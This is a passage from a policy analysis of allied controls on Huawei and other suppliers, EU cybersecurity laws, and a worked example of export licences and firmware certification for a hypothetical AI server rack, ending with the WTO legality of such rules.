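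British ministers announced in July 2020 that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, told parliament that the ban and the limits set in January would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Huawei's annual revenue in Britain fell 85 per cent, from £1.26 billion in 2019 to £188.2 million in 2024, BusinessCloud reported.

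The Banbury centre stayed open because Huawei and the NCSC moved it to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, in November 2020. Huawei still owned the company indirectly, but the company was not on the Entity List. Allies could avoid such workarounds by exempting approved inspectors from their export controls in advance.

### Prague and the 5G toolbox

Other governments were looking for a common way to judge suppliers. In May 2019 officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague with representatives of the EU, NATO and industry, according to the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary*. The Czech chairman published the results as *The Prague Proposals* (2019), a set of non-binding recommendations.

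BloombergQuint's *Countries Seek United 5G Security Approach Amid Huawei Concerns* quotes one recommendation that customers should be able to learn the "origin and pedigree of components and software" that affect a product's security. This was close to a firmware provenance rule. The United States endorsed the proposals, but they did not create a standard record for suppliers to provide or a body to check it.

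In October 2019, the EU's members published a joint assessment of 5G risks. They warned about suppliers from "hostile" countries, or from countries without legislative or democratic checks and balances, but did not single out China (ChinaFile's *The Future of Huawei in Europe* (2019)). In January 2020 they agreed a set of measures known as the 5G toolbox, under which each government would assess suppliers' risk profiles, restrict those it considered high-risk and encourage operators to use several suppliers. Restrictions could include excluding a company from the most sensitive parts of a network, such as its core (European Commission 2020).

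Member states were slow to use the toolbox. By June 2023, 24 of the 27 had adopted or were preparing laws that would let them restrict suppliers, but only 10 had imposed restrictions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted report on Member States' progress in implementing the EU Toolbox*. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, called this "too slow" and said the Commission would remove Huawei and ZTE from its own internal networks (Clasen, *EU Commission Bans Huawei, ZTE, Urges Countries To Do Same*). Fourteen months later, the number of states that had imposed restrictions had risen to 11 (Kroet, 2024).

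These counts show that governments made different decisions despite having common criteria. A government could agree that a supplier's home country mattered and still decide that replacing its equipment would cost too much. The counts do not measure how strict the restrictions were, or how many risky suppliers a country had to begin with.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, whatever country they come from. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including servers and their firmware. Makers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 a product must meet the act's cybersecurity requirements before anyone can sell it in the EU (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

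Makers will have to fix vulnerabilities and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also compile a software bill of materials covering at least the components they included directly. A server maker could therefore record AMI's MegaRAC as one item without listing everything inside it. Regulators can ask for the list, but the maker need not publish it or say who wrote the software or where.

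The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates that standard to 18 November 2026, which leaves companies only about 13 months to prepare before the Act's main requirements take effect.

The update duty could conflict with American export controls. If IEIT sold a server with an AMD processor in Rotterdam in 2028, European law would require IEIT to provide security fixes to the Dutch customer, but the Entity List could bar AMD from supplying the code needed for them. An allied rule on firmware would have to specify which law takes priority.

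### High-risk suppliers and data centres

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act to turn parts of the 5G toolbox into binding law and extend them beyond telecoms. Under the original text, the Commission could designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. High-risk suppliers would lose access to EU funding, public contracts and standards work, and organisations in critical sectors might have to remove equipment they had bought legally (Jones Day, *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence*, 2026).

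Many governments wanted to keep more control over these decisions (Tar, 2026, *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*). They also objected to the proposed 36-month deadline for removing risky equipment from mobile networks. They wanted the deadline to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

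The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that replacing the equipment could use up money meant for 5G and 6G and disrupt services, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper and the operators would have to pay for the work, so both had reason to stress the cost. But the concern is reasonable, since Britain estimated that a narrower removal would cost £2 billion.

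At the end of November, the governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation, but kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*). Officials would still consider foreign governments' influence when assessing each sector's security. Huawei could still face restrictions, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could weaken Europe's influence.

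As of 9 December 2026, the member governments and the European Parliament had not yet agreed on a final text of the proposed revision.

The revised act could apply to data centres. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) advises companies in the critical sectors defined by NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity law, to start reviewing their suppliers. Those sectors include cloud computing and data-centre services, but NIS2's definition of a data-centre service excludes facilities that a company runs only for itself. A cloud provider could therefore have to remove a Chinese supplier's network cards, while an AI developer that trained models in its own building might not, unless it fell under NIS2 for another reason.

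Even for the cloud provider, the revision would control who supplied the equipment and would not create a record of who wrote its firmware.

### Testing the product or judging the supplier

The best argument for testing is that it finds real faults, whoever is responsible for them. The Banbury centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, and operators could act on them at once. A ban on Huawei would not have helped them find faults in the code already in their networks. Testing also lets a government keep a supplier it would struggle to replace, as Britain did with fibre broadband, and it does not require anyone to call China hostile.

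But the Banbury centre needed almost 40 specialists to inspect one company's code, and an AI server contains firmware from many companies. Inspectors also depend on the supplier to send them complete code, which Britain took years to get from Huawei.

Judging a supplier by its government avoids most of this work. It also addresses the risk that a government will order a company to sabotage a later update or stop supporting its equipment. The European Commission's *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity toolbox* makes this argument when it distinguishes suppliers by how likely certain foreign governments are to influence them. Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains* reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, agreed that supply-chain security should not be treated as a narrow technical question.

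The weakness of this approach is that it relies on predicting how a government will behave, and allies can disagree about that given the same facts. It can also remove a supplier with known, manageable flaws and leave buyers dependent on one whose code nobody has examined.

The danger can also come from allies. In 2020 the NCSC warned that further American sanctions might prevent Huawei from supporting equipment already in British networks. A European data centre full of Nvidia servers depends even more directly on American export policy. Nvidia would not have counted as a high-risk supplier under the 2019 test of democratic checks and balances, but the data centre could still lose its firmware updates if the United States changed its rules.

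## One allied rule worked through: licences and firmware certificates for a server rack

Following a hypothetical server rack from the factory to the customer helps identify what a joint allied rule on exports and firmware would have to settle.

The imaginary rack holds eight servers with eight accelerators each. The accelerators match Nvidia's B200 in computing power. A Californian company designed them, and TSMC made them in Taiwan on Dutch lithography machines. The high-bandwidth memory is South Korean. A Taiwanese-owned factory in Penang, Malaysia, assembles the rack, and a German cloud company buys it for a data centre in Frankfurt.

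Each server's BMC runs version 2.4 of the imaginary Texan vendor's firmware. Engineers in Texas wrote most of the code, a contractor in Taipei adapted it to the board, and the vendor's subsidiary in Shenzhen wrote the fan controls.

### Who could stop the rack?

The table shows which governments could require a licence at each step under current law, and what firmware evidence a joint rule could require.

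| Step | Who could require a licence | Firmware evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASML ships a lithography machine to Taiwan | Netherlands | None for the rack |
| Memory goes from South Korea to Taiwan | South Korea, if it lists the memory | Batch numbers only, as the memory runs little or no code |
| Accelerators go from Taiwan to Malaysia | United States; Taiwan, if it lists them | Each chip's certificate and the reference measurements for its firmware |
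| BMC firmware goes from Texas to Taipei and Penang | United States, mainly if a recipient is on the Entity List | Signature, hash, list of components and record of authors |
| The rack goes from Malaysia to Germany | Malaysia; United States for some owners and uses | Signed list of parts tied to each server |
| The German company rents out or resells the rack | United States for large rentals to Chinese companies; Germany for listed exports from the EU | Attestation reports and a record of updates |

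Dutch export controls don't extend to the rack, because the Netherlands has no foreign direct product rule to cover the chips that ASML's machines print. South Korea's control over the memory ends once TSMC has packaged it with the accelerator, but American law applies to the chip wherever it goes.

The US rule of November 2026 would probably require a licence for the delivery to Penang, because the factory's owner is Taiwanese. The German company could also need one later. Each accelerator has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000:

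64 × 36,000 = 2,304,000 TPP per rack

12,000,000 ÷ 2,304,000 ≈ 5.2 racks

It could rent five of these racks to Chinese companies without an American licence, but not six.

### Proposals for a joint regime

Just Security proposes a voluntary "CoCom 2.0" limited to the chip industry. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would first control chipmaking equipment, then the rest of the chip supply chain. The STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would direct the State Department to agree shared objectives with allies on equipment, materials, design software and skilled workers. The MATCH Act would put pressure on governments that held back.

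Trade agreements could supply the rewards. Under Article 5.2 of its agreement with the United States, Taiwan must write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations, and in return it gets better access to the American market.

The six proposed members include most of the countries on the rack's route, but not Malaysia. A joint regime for servers would need to include the countries that assemble them, even if those countries did not help draw up the list. Just Security's proposal also covers only exports, so it would not help Germany find out about the fan controls from Shenzhen.

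Allen and Goldston recommend that allies stop their citizens from helping advanced chip plants in China, adopt China-specific restrictions on AI chips, and create their own versions of the foreign direct product rule. They also call on both allies and Washington to impose heavier penalties, perhaps including prison, and to put more money into licensing and enforcement.

Allied versions of the foreign direct product rule would affect the rack most. The Netherlands could control chips made on ASML's machines, and South Korea could control servers containing its memory. But the Penang factory might need permission from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Malaysia for one delivery, and from Japan too if TSMC had used Japanese equipment. The recommendation is practical only if the allies agree to accept one another's licences. China gave itself a similar power over foreign-made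 goods in 2024, so a company with Chinese technology in its products might also need China's permission.

CSIS, which published those recommendations, has also published a case against imposing alignment on allies. *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments would need slow and unpopular legal changes to join a small regime for lithography machines. It adds that BIS has lost staff who negotiated earlier deals, cut back contact with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings. This is a serious practical objection, because someone has to settle the technical details of any joint rule. The paper's claim that the two governments cannot control items outside the Wassenaar list is much weaker, since both did so in 2023.

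Matching national lists are more realistic than a single list, although a single list would be easiest for the Penang factory, which could look up each part once. The EU could not impose a single list, and most allies avoid rules that single out China. Experts could instead agree on one technical description of the rack's accelerators, and each government could adopt it under its own law. Malaysia could copy the wording without joining the group.

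### Who may refuse the sale?

If a Chinese company bought control of the German cloud company a month before delivery, the United States could require a licence because of the new owner, and Malaysia could withhold its export permit. Taiwan could do nothing because it would already have let the chips leave.

A CoCom-style veto would let any member block the rack's export, even if only to hold back a commercial competitor. Letting each government decide on its own exports would avoid that, but the United States could still block the export because its law applies to the chip wherever it goes.

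Members of the Australia Group control exports that could help make chemical and biological weapons. If one member has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical one. Applied to the rack, this compromise would stop the buyer from trying one government after another, while each government would keep its final decision.

The difficult case is a sale that the United States approves and its allies oppose. Under a mutual duty to consult, the Netherlands could have questioned the US approval of almost 880,000 AI chips for China, though the United States might not accept such a duty.

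### Accepting another country's certificate

Germany could test version 2.4 itself or accept another government's test. Governments have accepted one another's security tests since the late 1990s under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The Common Criteria are shared requirements for testing IT products. A manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to test its product, a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other members recognise that certificate.

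Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them. The United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia issue them. China is not a member. Taiwan is not a member either, so the Taipei contractor's code would need a certificate from another country.

Under the arrangement, members normally recognise certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, or up to the fourth if the product meets a shared set of requirements called a collaborative protection profile. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, a higher certificate without such a profile counts only as level two. Evaluators generally start to check the security of the developer's premises at level three and to examine source code at level four. Without a shared profile, Germany could therefore be accepting a certificate for version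 2.4 issued without either check.

Writing a profile for BMC firmware could take years. The profile for dedicated security components, which protect keys and perform cryptographic operations, is a fair comparison. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, its drafters asked for comments on an early document in December 2016 and published the first version in September 2020. At that pace, a BMC profile begun in January 2027 would be ready in autumn 2030.

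Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, although it still accepts them. Its National Cyber Security Centre cited weak demand and said that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole. The agency was also overseeing tests of Huawei's equipment in Banbury at the time, so it evidently still saw value in examining a product closely when it was worried enough about the supplier.

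A certificate also does not establish whether the supplier is trustworthy. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page advises buyers assessing risk to consider the vendor's reputation, reliability and country of origin, and not to rely on a certificate alone.

A joint certificate for the rack could deal with this by separating the technical results, which every ally would accept, from a record of who wrote each component, who employed them and where they worked. Each government would decide how to act on that record. Germany might accept the Shenzhen fan controls after a source review, while an American agency rejected them. The EU's 5G toolbox also left such decisions to each government, but with the certificate they would at least be judging the same facts.

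The vendor might not want to maintain two versions of its firmware, so it would probably have the fan controls rewritten in Texas for all its customers. The strictest large customer's rule could then apply to all the others.

The record of who wrote the firmware would be the hardest part to verify. Baker and colleagues, in their study of how states could check one another's AI use, suggest interviewing staff and rewarding whistleblowers, which require no new technology. Both methods would suit firmware, because a programmer's colleagues usually know where that person works. But Beijing might obstruct inquiries in Shenzhen. Under regulations from April 2026, it can forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign rules that it considers an unjustified extension of another country's law.

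### Keys and reference measurements

The Texan vendor should keep its own signing key. If a government held it, that government could sign altered firmware for every ally's servers, and the other allies would have little reason to trust the signature.

The allies could still require more than the vendor's signature. Suppose Germany, Japan and the United States each hold a key, and the BMC accepts an update only with the vendor's signature and any two of theirs. No single government could then approve a secret change or block a repair. For chip features that can enforce rules as well as check them, Baker and colleagues similarly recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. However, designers would have to build the extra checks into the BMC from the start.

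Reference measurements are less sensitive, because the hash of genuine firmware does not need to be secret. The vendor would publish the hash for version 2.4, and an allied reviewer would rebuild the firmware and confirm that the hash matches. Several countries could keep copies of the public log, so the Frankfurt data centre could still check its servers if a dispute cut off access to the American copy.

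The same hardware could protect the rack in transit. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) writes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that some servers will not start until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer. A thief who took the rack between Penang and Frankfurt would then have trouble using it. Ruiloba Portilla also suggests that importers could use attestation to prove that they are using American chips as they promised. The German inspector and the American licensing officer might then rely on the same signed reports, but they could not use them to find out who was renting the chips.

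### Approving updates quickly

Version 2.4 will soon be out of date. Suppose the rack has six kinds of firmware and each gets four updates a year:

6 × 4 = 24 reviews a year

If five governments tested every update separately, they would carry out 120 reviews. Mutual recognition would save most of that work, but the vendor would still have to wait for the first approval.

France and Germany already recognise each other's fixed-time certificates, under an agreement published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Evaluators have a set amount of time to look for weaknesses, so the manufacturer knows roughly when to expect an answer. Fixed-time evaluation would suit routine updates but would be too slow for a flaw that attackers were already using.

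Urgent fixes need a separate procedure. Two of the allied key holders could check within 48 hours that an update changed only the faulty code, then sign it and leave the full review for the following month. If the reviewers then found a problem, the vendor would have to issue another version. A standing export licence could cover such fixes for every approved data centre, so nobody would have to apply for one during an attack. The allies would have to decide separately whether companies on the Entity List could receive them.

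### Who pays for lost sales?

The benefits and costs of a joint rule would fall on different companies. The German buyer would get a better-documented rack and the Californian designer would keep its sale, but ASML could lose business in China. CSIS puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for the United States.

The buyer might also face higher costs. CSIS warns that cutting the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC off from equipment and servicing would worsen a worldwide shortage. Memory prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and forecasters expected data centres to account for 70 per cent of the year's demand. The rack's high-bandwidth memory is Korean, but its servers also need ordinary memory, which would probably cost more.

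Neither Just Security nor Allen and Goldston propose a fund to compensate companies. One way to pay for it would be a levy on AI servers. If the rack cost $3 million, a 1 per cent levy would raise $30,000:

$1 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 33,000 racks

The fund would need to cover lost profit, which is smaller than lost sales, and should exclude sales that ASML would have lost anyway. In December 2025 China told its chip plants to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, although CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography companies can meet only about 1 per cent of the country's needs.

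Washington could instead share with the Dutch the 25 per cent payment it arranged to take from Nvidia's H200 sales to China. That would be awkward, since it would compensate the Dutch for giving up sales to China with money from American sales there. Better trade terms, like Taiwan's, are easier to negotiate, but they benefit a whole country and may do little for the company that lost the business.

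### Would a joint rule be legal under WTO law?

Two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, limit export controls. Article XI bans most restrictions on imports and exports other than duties, taxes and similar charges, and the ban covers restrictive export licences. Article I requires a member to give every other member the same treatment. A rule that let the rack go to Frankfurt but not to Shanghai would appear to breach both articles.

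China made these arguments in its December 2022 complaint about the American chip controls. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security. Four years later, no panel has heard the case. The US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists it as pending.

Governments have avoided this question since 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences. Jaffe (2026) recounts in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that the members voted 17–1 for the United States without deciding whether the licences breached Article I. The members relied mainly on Article XXI, the security exception. Czechoslovakia had argued that almost anything could add to a country's "war potential", so an exception that broad would have no limit. South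 Korea challenged Japan's controls on chipmaking chemicals in 2019 but withdrew the case in 2023, before any ruling.

Article XXI lets a member take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in certain circumstances. The two that matter for the rack are trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies.

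WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. It held that a government may largely define its own security interests, but that a panel can decide whether an emergency exists. It defined an emergency to include armed conflict and "heightened tension or crisis", according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified.

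A 2020 panel also required a plausible link between the emergency and the measure. It accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, and excused restrictions that kept Qatari companies from enforcing their rights in Saudi Arabia. But it did not excuse the Saudi refusal to prosecute a broadcaster pirating Qatari television, because it found no such link.

The United States lost a series of cases in December 2022. Third World Network reported that panels found no war or emergency that could justify US tariffs on steel and aluminium. Another panel rejected the US requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China".

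Jaffe calls the legality of the American chip controls "a surprisingly close call". Refusing to sell the rack to a Chinese military laboratory would be fairly easy to defend, but refusing every company in China would be harder, especially while the United States was approving large sales of other AI chips there. China also quotes American law on preserving US leadership in technology as evidence of an economic motive. The Dutch government gave a similar aim when it announced its 2023 controls. A joint rule would be legally safer if its text explained the military risk and left out commercial leadership.

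The firmware certificate raises a different problem because it would restrict imports. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade allows product rules for national security, but they may not discriminate by country or restrict trade more than necessary. A test that applied equally to code from Texas, Taipei and Shenzhen would have a good chance of meeting that standard. A ban on all code by Chinese authors would probably have to rely on the security exception.

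Losing a WTO case would affect allies differently. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, so some disputes never reach a settlement, as Inquirer Business' *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* notes. Washington can leave an unfavourable ruling unresolved by appealing it. That is much harder for the EU and Japan, which have joined China in a substitute system of appeals by arbitration. If China challenged a joint rule, the Netherlands and Japan could therefore face a binding decision on controls that the United States had pressed them to adopt.
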